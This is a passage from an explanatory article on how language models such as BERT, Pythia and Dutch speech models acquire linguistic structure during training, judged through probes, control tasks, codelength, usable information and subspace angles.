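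The word-form result also has weaknesses. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues tested Pythia at 27 checkpoints, but only two of these, steps 1,000 and 3,000, fall between 2 and 10 billion tokens, and the next is step 13,000, so the date of the plateau is approximate. With 32 pairs, individual pairs can also affect the overall result. The two smallest Pythia models tested, 70M and 160M, never learned to prefer "He sees you." to "He see you.", and Pythia models at several sizes gave "This book is my." a higher probability than "This book is mine." The researchers attribute the second error to the frequency of "is my" in the training text. Frequency could equally help a model get other pairs right before it has learned any grammatical rule.

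### Speech models trained on Dutch

Speech models have to find words in a continuous signal, while text models receive input already divided into words and word fragments. This makes speech models a useful test of how far the order of acquisition depends on the input. In *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, De Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026) trained six models on 831 hours of spoken Dutch, using two seeds for each of three training methods. Wav2Vec2 learns to tell the right masked stretch of sound from wrong ones. The first version of HuBERT predicts categories derived from simple acoustic features, and the second predicts categories derived from the inner layers of the first.

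The researchers tested nine levels of structure, from acoustics through phones (individual speech sounds), syllables and words to syntactic dependencies, every 1,000 training steps up to step 100,000. They mostly avoided classifier accuracy, citing work by Saphra and Lopez on its insensitivity to change. For phones, syllables, word forms and parts of speech, they measured how clearly the categories form separate clusters. They also ran all the tests on a Wav2Vec2 model trained on sounds other than speech. This control is stricter than an untrained network because it has learned to process sound but not Dutch.

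Acoustic structure emerged first and was nearly complete after 10,000 steps. Most of the linguistic scores in Wav2Vec2 rose above the control around then, but the score for part of speech did so only around step 25,000 and the score for syntactic dependencies around step 50,000. Syntax consistently emerged last, and when the researchers extended the training of some models to 200,000 steps, dependencies were the only structure that kept improving in all of them.

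This is almost the reverse of a form-before-meaning order, at least for words and syntax. Measures of word meaning sometimes peaked before the measure of word form, and all of them peaked before syntax. De Heer Kloots and colleagues caution that their meaning scores may partly reflect the sound of words, since supposed homophones can differ slightly in pronunciation. They suspect that syntax is late because it requires context beyond the single word, which would also fit the late clausal relations in BERT. Part of speech is early in text models, probably because a probe can mostly predict it from the word's identity, which a speech model first has to extract from the audio.

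The training method changed the order too. In Wav2Vec2 and the first HuBERT, the levels developed one after another with some overlap, while in the second HuBERT they developed much more in parallel. The two seeds of each method gave similar orders, so the difference between methods is unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison between levels is less certain because clustering scores, correlations and parsing accuracy are on different scales, and the researchers could only compare when each one reached 95% of its own maximum.

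### Differences between seeds and two outlier runs

In text models, probe scores rise at similar points in training across seeds. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found only minor differences in macro-F1 across their five BERT seeds, though semantic tags varied more than most other properties. Van der Wal and colleagues describe consistent trajectories across ten seeds at each Pythia size.

Models with similar scores can still give different answers. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers to multiple-choice questions with those of the original run, using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa peaked at about 0.7 near step 1,000, when the models were perhaps all making the same simple mistakes. By step 10,000 it had fallen to about 0.5, where it stayed until the end of training.

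Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model, went wrong. Three kinds of measurement revealed this, including accuracy at the final checkpoint on four question-answering and word-prediction benchmarks. These were the only runs whose accuracy on any benchmark was more than two standard deviations from the mean for their model size. Both also had loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the training error.

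Van der Wal and colleagues also calculated 14 statistics of the weights at every checkpoint, such as their average size and spread, and used a hidden Markov model to sort the checkpoints into five states. Normal runs passed through the five states in order. The two outliers entered the third state too early, skipped the fourth and later fell back from the fifth to earlier ones, when their accuracy dropped sharply. Their weights departed from the normal path long before accuracy dropped, but this doesn't yet provide a practical warning, because the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final accuracy reliably.

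The two-standard-deviation rule can also miss failures. If eight of ten runs score the same and the other two are equally bad, the bad runs lower the mean and widen the spread so much that they lie exactly two standard deviations below the mean, however bad they are, and the rule does not mark them. The rule worked here because the failures were unequal, with seed 4 much worse than the other. The loss spikes and weight statistics therefore matter, because they do not depend on the same cut-off.

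Van der Wal and colleagues identified the outliers without using probe scores. They plot the 410M probe results as an average over all ten seeds with a band for the standard deviation, so a bad run would widen the band but not appear as a separate curve. It is therefore unclear whether seeds 3 and 4 lost linguistic information when their accuracy collapsed, or kept it in a form a probe could read. Separate probe curves for these two runs would show which happened, and the checkpoints needed to produce them are public.

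## How easily the information can be extracted, and whether the model learned it

A probe can score well on a network that has not learned anything. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, for example, got scores above 0.60 for part of speech and coreference from untrained BERT models. A good score at a later checkpoint could therefore be due mostly to the probe rather than the language model. Researchers have tried to separate the two contributions by training probes on meaningless labels and by measuring how easily a probe can extract the information.

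### What a probe can learn from random vectors

In an untrained BERT, each token's starting vector is random but the same wherever the token appears. These vectors are nearly at right angles to one another, so a linear probe can raise the "determiner" score for "the" with little effect on other words. With enough labelled examples, the probe in effect memorises the usual tag of each common word, and the model contributes only a consistent vector for each word.

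A dictionary that gives each word a single part of speech tags most English words correctly, because most have one usual part of speech. However, it gives both occurrences of "can" in "She can open the can" the same tag. For coreference, a list of pronouns helps. A macro-F1 of 0.60 is also less impressive for coreference than for part-of-speech tagging, because a probe that always chooses the more common of two labels can score almost 0.50, while one that always chooses the same tag out of 51 would score close to zero.

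Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found the same problem in ELMo, an LSTM-based model that preceded BERT. They kept ELMo's trained word vectors but put an untrained network on top. A linear probe for part of speech reached 96.3% accuracy on this hybrid and 96.6% on ELMo's fully trained second layer. By accuracy alone, training that layer made almost no difference.

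### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang address this by measuring how well the same probe can memorise. In their control task for part of speech, they draw a random tag for each word in the vocabulary, with common tags more likely than rare ones, and give that tag to every occurrence of the word. If they draw "determiner" for "can", they label it a determiner in every sentence. These labels don't depend on grammar, so a probe can learn them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

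| Representation, with a linear probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained word vectors, untrained layers | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |
| ELMo, first layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

The second layer now looks clearly different from the untrained network. The probe has more trouble identifying individual words there, yet it tags them just as well, so it probably relies on something more general than word identity. The type of probe matters more than the layer. On ELMo's first layer, a probe with 1,000 hidden units scored 97.3% on the real task and 92.8% on the control task, and the difference gives a selectivity of 4.5. A probe with ten hidden units scored only 0.1 points lower on the real task and had a selectivity of 16.6.

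Researchers still use control tasks. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents them as a baseline for probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to models with 7B and 8B parameters.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues object in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that selectivity penalises memorisation, even though memorising words is part of knowing a language. They also point out that the control task removes ambiguity, since each word has exactly one tag. A lookup table with no learned weights would solve the task for every word in the training set.

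*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the claim that only the probe can learn the random tags, after a probe that looked selective by other tests scored 74% on the control task. A vector that identifies the word also determines the word's random tag, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. Selectivity could therefore rise between two checkpoints because words become harder to identify, even if the model represents grammar no better.

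### Codelength, term by term

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, introduced codelength to measure the probe's effort directly. In their setup, a sender transmits the labels to a receiver who has only the representations.

Suppose first that Alice and Bob already have the same trained probe. Bob can compute the probe's probabilities for each token himself, so Alice needs few bits to send a label when the probe is confident and correct. A label to which the probe gives probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9 and 3.3 bits for 0.1. Without a probe, each of the 51 part-of-speech tags would take $\log_2 51$, or about 5.7 bits.

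But Bob does not have the probe, so Alice must also send its weights. If she sent all 39,168 weights of the part-of-speech probe at a fixed precision, each extra binary digit per weight would add 39,168 bits to the message. Most of that precision would be wasted, because many weights hardly affect the predictions. Voita and Titov therefore describe each weight by a distribution with a mean and a spread. A wide spread means a rough value is good enough.

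Alice and Bob also agree in advance on a prior $\gamma$, which is the distribution of weights they expect before Alice looks at the labels. If $\beta$ is the distribution of weights after training, the total codelength is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\beta}\Big[-\sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)\Big] + \mathrm{KL}(\beta\,\|\,\gamma).$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to encode the labels $y_i$ given the representations $x_i$, averaged over the probe's possible weights $\theta$. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log_2 \beta(\theta) - \log_2 \gamma(\theta)$, which measures how far the trained weights differ from the prior.

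A single weight illustrates the second term. If the prior is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a weight that keeps this distribution adds 0 bits. A weight with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.1 adds about 5.5 bits. Specifying that weight ten times as precisely, with a standard deviation of 0.01, raises this to 8.8 bits.

The actual prior strongly favours weights near zero. In the probes of Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, the weights attached to each of the 768 input numbers share a scale. Training can therefore save bits by shrinking that scale until the input number has no effect. Because training minimises the whole sum $L$, the probe uses a more complicated rule only if the rule saves more bits on the labels than it takes to encode.

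Voita and Titov also use an online code, in which Alice never sends the probe's weights. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels without using a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses hers to compress the next portion. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has all the labels. The code is short when a probe can learn the property from few examples.

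### Two checkpoints with the same accuracy

Suppose probes on an early and a later checkpoint of one model are tested on the same 10,000 tokens. They choose the same tag for every token, and 9,500 of these tags are correct, so their accuracy and macro-F1 are identical. When the tag is correct, the early checkpoint's probe gives it a probability of 0.8 and the later checkpoint's probe gives it 0.95. Both probes give the correct tag a probability of 0.1 when they are wrong.

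At the early checkpoint, encoding the labels takes 9,500 × 0.322 + 500 × 3.322 = 4,719 bits. Suppose that encoding the probe's weights takes another 3,000 bits there and 2,000 at the later checkpoint, where the probe needs fewer input numbers. For the untrained model, suppose that the probe gives the correct tag a probability of 0.7 on the 8,000 tokens it gets right and 0.05 on the rest, and that encoding its weights takes 6,000 bits.

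| | Untrained model | Early checkpoint | Later checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 95% | 95% |
| Bits for the labels | 12,760 | 4,719 | 2,364 |
| Bits for the weights | 6,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Codelength | 18,760 | 7,719 | 4,364 |
| Codelength ratio | 1 | 0.41 | 0.23 |

The codelength ratio falls from 0.41 to 0.23 between the two trained checkpoints, although the probes make exactly the same predictions.

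Differences of this size occur in real models. In *An Analysis on How Pre-Trained Language Models Learn Different Aspects*, Gjinika, Arici and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Pythia 160M to detect ungrammatical sentences such as "What has Melissa looked like paintings and Erin revealed?" At the final checkpoint, accuracy was very high in all layers and averaged 97.55%, but compression ranged from 2.1 to 10 across the layers, or about 0.48 to 0.10 bits per label. Compression is the number of bits needed to send the labels without a probe divided by the online codelength, so a higher value means the information is easier to extract.

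### How far to trust codelength

Codelength can also separate real labels from random ones when accuracy does not. On ELMo's word vectors, Voita and Titov's probe was more accurate on the control task, which uses random labels (96.3%), than on real parts of speech (93.7%). But encoding the control labels took 267,000 bits, compared with 163,000 for the real ones. Across ten probe designs tested on these vectors, accuracy was higher on the control task in eight cases, while codelength was shorter for the real labels in all ten.

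Voita and Titov's two codes agree on most results, as they conclude, but disagree on coreference in ELMo's second layer. With the variational code, which sends the probe's weights, encoding the labels took more bits for the trained layer than for an untrained one (56,800 against 54,300). With the online code, it took fewer (55,000 against 65,000). The choice of code therefore determines whether training appears to have helped. Accuracy was higher for the trained layer (92.2% against 90.4%). The disagreement matters for the checkpoint studies because both rely on the variational code.

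### Codelength over training

In BERT, the codelength ratio falls steeply while F1 rises, and it keeps falling afterwards. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that part-of-speech information became steadily easier to extract after step 10,000, when F1 had almost stopped improving. Coreference, question answering and natural language inference also gained little in F1 while their codelengths kept improving. For question answering, F1 stays mostly near the 50% baseline, so codelength is the main evidence that the representation improves at all.

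The published curves combine the bits for the labels with the bits for the probe's weights, so a lower ratio could mean more confident predictions, a simpler probe, or both. Plotting the two parts separately across BERT's checkpoints, as Voita and Titov did for ELMo, would show how much each contributes to the late gains. The coreference result is also less certain than the part-of-speech result because the two codes gave conflicting results for ELMo.

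In Pythia, van der Wal and colleagues found no comparable long decline. The ratio starts to improve around step 1,000 and stabilizes around step 10,000, at about the same time as F1. This does not necessarily conflict with the BERT result, because Pythia processes much more text per step: by about step 13,000, it has processed as much as BERT does in its entire training. Measured by amount of text, BERT's slow improvement after step 10,000 therefore falls within a period that Pythia has nearly completed when its curve flattens.

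Codelength can also get worse during training. Gjinika and colleagues followed compression in the last layer of three Pythia models on five sentence-classification tasks. Most of the improvement came in the first 41 billion tokens of training. After about 150 to 180 billion tokens, compression fell markedly in the 70M and 160M models on every task except one that mixed several kinds of grammatical error, where it had always been low. It did not fall this way in the 410M model. The researchers suggest that the last layer specialises in predicting tokens and loses other linguistic information. The middle layers of the 160M model did not show the same decline, so a probe that combines all layers, like those in the two main studies, could miss the last layer's decline by giving more weight to the middle layers.

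### The objection that training adds no information

Codelength measures how hard information is to extract, but researchers often describe a shorter code as "more information". Pimentel and colleagues argue that, in the standard sense of information, no representation can contain more information than the sentence it came from.

1. The information that a representation $R$ holds about a label $T$ is their mutual information, $I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$. This is the uncertainty about the label minus the uncertainty that remains for someone who has the representation and can use it perfectly.
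2. A trained model computes its representations from the sentence $S$ by a fixed procedure, with no outside source of information about the label.
3. Processing data cannot increase its mutual information with anything else. This is a theorem, the data-processing inequality, and it implies $I(T;R) \le I(T;S)$.
4. No two different sentences produce the same representations, so it is possible in principle to reconstruct the sentence from them. Reconstruction is also processing, which gives $I(T;S) \le I(T;R)$.

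Together, the two inequalities imply that BERT's representations contain exactly as much information about parts of speech as the plain text does. The proof doesn't depend on what the weights are, so it applies equally to an untrained network or to any checkpoint that meets the fourth premise, and mutual information would stay constant over training.

The fourth premise is the only one that could fail for technical reasons. Pimentel and colleagues defend it by arguing that sentences can be listed one by one while the space of possible vectors is continuous, so there is essentially no chance that two sentences share exactly the same vector. They set aside the limited precision of computer arithmetic. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that attention and other transformer operations are not invertible for arbitrary inputs, but accepts that language models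 are invertible on actual text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (2025) also argues that language models are invertible.

For Pythia, the premise needs a small change, because a single vector can contain at most the information in the text up to that point. The rest of the argument is the same.

Pimentel and colleagues conclude that the best probe for estimating mutual information is the most accurate one, however complex, because a weaker probe underestimates the information. On this view, the question of whether the representation encodes the property or the probe has learned the task has no answer, because the two are equivalent.

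Their own experiments show how far real probes are from this ideal. They compared a multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives each word one vector regardless of context, in eleven languages. In English, BERT's representations reduced uncertainty about part of speech by 0.16 bits per word more than fastText's did, out of an initial 3.61 bits. In six languages, BERT did slightly worse than fastText, including Turkish, where the difference was 0.13 bits. Under their theory, BERT cannot contain less information than fastText, so the worse results must come from probes that failed to extract all the information in the vectors.

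### Information for a limited reader

The usual reply rejects the first premise. Mutual information assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, and for such a reader an encrypted message is as informative as the plain text. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define a version for limited readers. They first fix a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average cost in bits that any predictor in the family can achieve for the label $Y$ when it has $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y)$ is the lowest cost without $X$. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

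$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X).$$

If the family contains every possible function, usable information is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller family, the data-processing inequality no longer holds, and computation can create usable information.

For example, suppose a representation has one number for the subject (1 if plural, −1 if singular) and another for the verb, and all four combinations are equally common. The label is whether the subject and verb agree. A linear probe can only add a weighted contribution from each number, but whether a plural subject is evidence for agreement depends on the verb. The best linear probe therefore gives each label a probability of 50% every time. Its loss is one bit per label, the same as without access to the representation, so the usable information is zero.

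A later layer could multiply the two numbers and store the product, which is 1 when they agree and −1 when they don't. A linear probe could then predict every label, so the usable information for linear probes would be one bit. Mutual information is one bit both before and after the multiplication. Usable information for probes with a hidden layer also stays the same, because they could already do the multiplication themselves.

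In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) use V-information to answer Pimentel and colleagues. Hewitt's group accepts the theorem but denies that the goal of probing is to estimate mutual information. A system that assigned each sentence a unique number would match BERT in mutual information but be useless for almost any purpose.

The two sides partly agree. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that BERT may make syntactic information easier to extract, and they end by urging researchers to define ease of extraction rigorously. V-information and codelength both try to do so. The objection still applies, but only to wording, since a claim that a model has gained information is incomplete unless it specifies the method used to extract it.

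### What "more information" means at a later checkpoint

The two main studies measure information using a linear probe with a sparse prior and a fixed set of labelled sentences. In these studies, "more information at step 100,000 than at step 10,000" means that encoding the same labels with this probe takes fewer bits, including the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. Changing the probe, the prior or the labelled sentences can change the result.

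The choice of probe determines which changes count. In the agreement example, a linear probe would show a large gain from the multiplication, but a more powerful probe would show none. Hewitt and colleagues treat the choice of probe family as a hypothesis about how the model encodes a property, which is better than treating one kind of probe as correct.

The prior favours probes that use few input coordinates. If training rotates a property from one coordinate into a mixture of many, the best linear prediction is just as accurate, but the probe may need more non-zero weights and a longer code. A change in the codelength ratio can therefore partly reflect how closely the encoding aligns with individual coordinates. Such a rotation would not change V-information for unrestricted linear probes.

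The amount of labelled data also affects codelength. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) imagine one representation that contains the right answer with some errors, and another from which a probe can work out the answer perfectly after many examples. The first has the shorter code on a small dataset and the second on a large one. The ranking of two checkpoints could likewise depend on dataset size. Whitney and colleagues propose fixing a target level of error and measuring how hard it is for a probe to reach it. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues' codelength ratios are hard to compare across tasks because they had about 116,000 training sentences for part of speech but fewer than 8,000 for semantic tags.

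The choice of baseline can have an even larger effect. To encode part-of-speech labels, Voita and Titov needed 483,000 bits with ELMo's trained word vectors alone, 273,000 with untrained layers on top of those vectors, and 209,000 with the trained first layer. The trained layer's total is 0.43 times that of the word vectors and 0.77 times that of the untrained layers. The untrained layers, which mix neighbouring words using random weights, provide much of the apparent benefit of context.

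The BERT and Pythia studies use a baseline that is easier to beat, because at step 0 the word vectors are random too. Their ratios therefore reflect both learning what kind of word each one is and learning to use context. If training only moved the word vectors of all nouns closer together, the probe would no longer have to memorise each noun separately, and the codelength ratio would fall even though the model still could not tell the two uses of "can" apart.

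Conditional probing, a method from Hewitt and colleagues, can separate these two kinds of learning. It trains one probe on the word's starting vector alone and another on the starting vector together with a later layer's representation. The second probe's improvement over the first measures what the later layer adds to the information in the starting vector. In RoBERTa, ordinary probing suggests that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Using conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues found that only the part available from the starting vector fades, while the part that depends on context persists much deeper into the network. Applying the method to successive checkpoints would show how much of the late improvement in BERT's part-of-speech codelength comes from better use of context.

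## Where the information lies and how far it moves

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues locate a property in a model by examining the probe's weights, which indicate both its directions and its depth. The directions keep rotating long after the probe's scores level off, and they have almost nothing in common across seeds. The depth also changes during training, but it is much the same across seeds.

### How to calculate a subspace angle

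A part-of-speech probe for BERT is a matrix with 768 rows and 51 columns, one for each tag. Each column is a direction in the representation, and together the columns span a subspace of up to 51 dimensions. Comparing the probes $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ from two checkpoints takes four steps:

1. Replace the columns of each matrix with an orthonormal basis, a set of perpendicular directions of length one that spans the same subspace. Call the two bases $Q_A$ and $Q_B$.
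2. Multiply them to get $M = Q_A^\top Q_B$. Each entry of $M$ is the cosine of the angle between a basis direction of one subspace and a basis direction of the other.
3. Compute the singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ of $M$. The choice of basis within a subspace is arbitrary, so the individual entries of $M$ mean little. The singular values don't depend on that choice. The first is the cosine for the closest pair of directions, one from each subspace, and the second is the cosine for the closest pair at right angles to those, and so on.
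4. Convert each singular value to an angle, $\varphi_i = \arccos \sigma_i$.

For example, suppose the vectors are three-dimensional and the first probe's subspace is a horizontal plane. The second probe's subspace is the same plane tilted 30 degrees about a line in it. Both planes contain that line, so the first singular value is 1 and the first angle is 0 degrees. The second singular value is 0.87, so the second angle is 30 degrees.

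The result is a list of angles, but the published curves show one number per task. The mean is the most natural summary, and *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* uses it for the same purpose. In the example, the mean is 15 degrees, which describes neither the edge nor the tilt.

The angle does not measure any change inside the subspace, such as doubling all the probe's weights or swapping nouns and verbs within the same 51 dimensions.

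A large angle between two subspaces doesn't prove that they carry different content, either. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) points out that nearly perpendicular subspaces can still carry correlated values, because a model's vectors vary far more in some directions than in others. For example, the directions (1, 0, 0.1) and (0, 1, 0.1) are 89 degrees apart. If the vectors' third coordinate has 100 times the standard deviation of the other two, it dominates the projections onto both directions, and the correlation between those projections is 0.99.

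### Movement from one checkpoint to the next

In BERT, the subspaces turn particularly far after the first 100 steps, when probe scores have hardly begun to rise, and then less until about step 1,000. During the steep phase, from step 1,000 to step 10,000, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues measured an angle of about 45 degrees between each checkpoint and the next. By the end of training, the angle is between 5 and 20 degrees. The squared cosine of this angle gives the share of a direction's squared length that stays within the old subspace, which is 50% after a turn of 45 degrees and 88% after a turn of 20 degrees.

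Pythia follows a similar course at all five sizes from 14M to 410M. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the angle rises until about step 1,000, stays level until about step 10,000 and then falls to around 20 degrees. They also note that the size of the angle does not directly track macro-F1 or codelength. Large angles early in training go with better scores, but small angles later on can go with worse ones, as in the 14M model.

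The curves are hard to compare across phases because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced. BERT's early checkpoints are 100 steps apart up to step 1,000 and 1,000 steps apart after that. The steep phase begins just where the spacing changes, so the longer gap may account for part of the larger angle there. In Pythia, the angle rises over the early checkpoints, where the step number doubles from one checkpoint to the next. Even subspaces that turned at a constant rate would show a rising angle on this schedule.

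Late in BERT's training, the uneven spacing of the checkpoints hides how much the movement slows down. A turn of 45 degrees takes 1,000 steps in the steep phase, while a turn of 20 degrees between the last official checkpoints takes 100,000. If the late turn were steady and always in the same direction, it would amount to 0.2 degrees per 1,000 steps. If it consisted of 100 independent small turns, each would be about 2 degrees.

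The learning rate could also explain the late decline. In Pythia, the angle roughly follows the learning-rate schedule, peaking near step 2,000, when the warm-up ends, and then falling with the rate. The match is looser in BERT, where the subspaces turn a great deal around step 100 of the long warm-up, when the rate is only about 1% of its peak. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues therefore conclude that the angles do not strictly follow the schedule. Still, a small late angle could mean either that the encoding has converged or that each update has become too small to change it much. Raising the learning rate again at a late checkpoint would help distinguish these explanations.

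Some of the final 5 to 20 degrees may also be noise from the probe, because two probes trained on the same checkpoint from different random starts would not end up with identical matrices, especially for tags with few examples. Training several probes per checkpoint would measure this noise.

### How small turns add up

Both studies compare each checkpoint with its neighbour, so they don't show how far a subspace ends up from where it was much earlier. Suppose that a single direction in Pythia turns by 20 degrees in each of 13 intervals, which is the number of 10,000-step intervals between steps 13,000 and 143,000. If the turns are independent, they almost never fall in the same plane in a space with hundreds of dimensions, and the cosines multiply:

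$$\cos^{13}(20^\circ) \approx 0.45, \qquad \arccos(0.45) \approx 63^\circ.$$

Only about a fifth of the direction's squared length would then remain along its original line. But the total rotation depends on the directions of the individual turns. If they all continued in one plane, the direction would become perpendicular to its original line during the fifth interval. If it swung back and forth between two positions, it would never be more than 20 degrees from where it started.

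The same calculation for BERT's steep phase gives nine turns of 45 degrees between steps 1,000 and 10,000. If the turns were independent, the direction would end about 87 degrees from where it started, and almost none of the early encoding would remain. These figures are only illustrative, because nobody has shown that the turns are independent. Comparing distant checkpoints directly would measure the total change without that assumption, and a frozen probe is a practical way to do so.

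Evidence that doesn't depend on probes also shows continued movement. *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training* (2025) tracks the vectors a model looks up for each word before the first layer. Many linguistic features reach their peak correlation with the arrangement of these vectors after roughly 15% of training, which is about step 21,000 in Pythia. The study also measured the average distance of 1,000 randomly chosen vectors from their final positions, and found that the vectors keep moving after the linguistic features have stabilised. This matches the late drift that Shirin Abkenar and colleagues found.

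### Between seeds, the angles are close to chance

Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared BERT runs with different seeds at the same training step. The subspaces for a given task were consistently more than 80 degrees apart, which they call close to orthogonal. The angle was only about 60 degrees between their own early runs and the official ones, which start from the same weights but use slightly different text. They conclude that initial conditions affect representations more strongly than minor differences in the training data.

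To interpret these figures, we need to know what angle two unrelated subspaces would have. Take a random direction of length one in a space with $d$ dimensions. The squares of its $d$ coordinates add up to one, so each is $1/d$ on average. A subspace with $q$ dimensions therefore contains $q/d$ of the direction's squared length on average, which gives a typical angle of

$$\varphi_{\text{chance}} = \arccos\sqrt{q/d}.$$

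The next table applies this formula to the label counts of the probing tasks. The values are illustrative and assume that each probe uses as many directions as it has labels. Pythia 14M has a width of 128, and BERT and Pythia 160M have a width of 768.

| Task | Labels | Typical angle by chance, width 128 | Typical angle by chance, width 768 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coreference, sentiment | 2 | 83° | 87° |
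| A coarser part-of-speech scheme | 17 | 69° | 81° |
| Topic | 20 | 67° | 81° |
| Syntactic dependencies | 36 | 58° | 77° |
| Part of speech | 51 | 51° | 75° |
| Semantic tags | 69 | 43° | 73° |

An angle of just over 80 degrees between BERT seeds is therefore near chance, and slightly above chance for tasks with many labels. It may exceed chance because the prior pushes many probe weights towards zero, so a probe may use fewer directions than it has labels. A part-of-speech probe that used only 20 directions would have a chance level of 81 degrees instead of 75. How the researchers combined the separate angles could also matter, because averaging them gives a value a few degrees higher than this formula does.

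How much similarity an angle between two subspaces indicates depends heavily on the model's width. In Pythia 14M, two 69-dimensional subspaces must overlap in at least 10 dimensions, because the whole space has only 128. An angle of 43 degrees would be strong evidence of similarity in BERT but no evidence of it in Pythia 14M.

The formula also assumes that all directions are equally likely, which isn't true of a trained model, so a control from the model itself is safer. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) uses such a control on Google's Gemma 2 2B. It applies a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's vectors into separate features, and measures the angles between features in different layers, using those active on more than 10% of tokens. It then repeats the measurement with 100 randomly chosen rarer features per layer. The random features give median angles near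 90 degrees for every pair of layers, so the smaller angles between the common features reflect real structure. A comparable control for linguistic probes would be to train probes on random labels at both checkpoints and measure the angle between them.

The result for runs with the same initial weights is more informative, because 60 degrees is smaller than the angle expected by chance for every task in the table. At that angle, a quarter of a direction's squared length lies in the other run's subspace, compared with an expected 7% for unrelated part-of-speech subspaces. The two runs therefore still had something in common after training on different text.

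This does not clearly make the starting weights more important than the data. Runs with the same starting weights also begin with the same coordinate system, unlike runs with different seeds. The comparison therefore mixes the starting weights' effect on how the model organises the information with their effect on which coordinates it uses. Separating these effects would require aligning the runs, for example with the rotation that best maps one model's vectors onto the other's. The result also depends on how much the data changed, and the two BERT corpora were similar by design. The extra PolyPythias runs allow a cleaner comparison because they vary only the data or only the starting weights.

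### Overlap between tasks

Subspace angles can also compare two tasks at the same checkpoint, even when the probes were trained on different texts. In BERT, the subspaces for part of speech and syntactic dependencies are very similar. Coreference overlaps with both, at least early in training. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that the coreference probe uses the same features, such as whether a word is a pronoun. Named entities overlap with part of speech and semantic tags but less with dependencies. Question answering and natural language inference share part of their subspaces, and sentiment overlaps with both later in training. Topic overlaps little with most tasks, but somewhat with named entities and semantic tags.

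These patterns already exist at step 0, before training. They become more pronounced between steps 10,000 and 100,000, then weaken towards the end. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues interpret this as a period of sharing followed by specialisation. They suggest that training a model on several related tasks together might work best during the earlier period, but they didn't test this.

The overlap at step 0 must come from the labels and the random word vectors. "The" is always a determiner and almost always has the same dependency relation, so both probes have to pick out the same vector. Some of the later overlap presumably has the same origin. If training moves all determiners closer together, both probes can use the direction that now separates determiners from other words, and their subspaces become more similar.

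The number of labels also affects these comparisons. For two subspaces of different sizes, the chance level depends on the larger one. In BERT, the chance level is 73 degrees for coreference and semantic tags (2 and 69 labels) but 87 degrees for coreference and sentiment (2 and 2). Tasks with many labels therefore look somewhat similar to every other task, which may explain part of the overlap between topic and both named entities and semantic tags. The number of labels can't explain why question answering and natural language inference overlap, since they have only two and three labels.

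### Layers over the course of BERT's training

*BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline* (2019) introduced the idea that BERT handles different properties at different depths. Before neural networks became standard, language-processing software usually ran as a series of separate programs, each using the output of the one before. The study found the same sequence across the layers of a fully trained BERT model: part of speech first, then parsing, named entities, semantic roles and coreference. It also introduced the centre of gravity as a measure of depth.

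By following this measure over training, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that the sequence takes a long time to appear:

| Steps | Centre of gravity in BERT |
|---|---|
| 0 | Depends on whether the probe memorises starting vectors or uses random mixtures from later layers |
| 100–1,000 | Falls into the lower half of the network for every task |
| 1,000–10,000 | Climbs for all tasks while probe scores rise steeply |
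| 10,000–500,000 | Separates by task and then settles |

After the separation, syntactic tasks and the simpler semantic ones lie near the middle layers. Topic has moved lower, while sentiment and natural language inference have moved higher, and question answering has also moved higher, but less far. Step 500,000 is a quarter of the way through training, long after most task scores have stopped rising. Probing BERT at step 20,000 would give nearly the final part-of-speech score but not the final arrangement of tasks across layers.

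Müller-Eberstein and colleagues suggest that the early dip occurs because context becomes useful in the lower layers first. The first layer receives word vectors directly, so it can learn to combine neighbouring words before the layers above it receive useful input. The later climb fits this explanation, but the study didn't intervene on the layers to test it.

The centre of gravity varies little across the five seeds, while the subspace angles vary more. This is the best evidence in the BERT study that some aspect of where linguistic information lies is reproducible.

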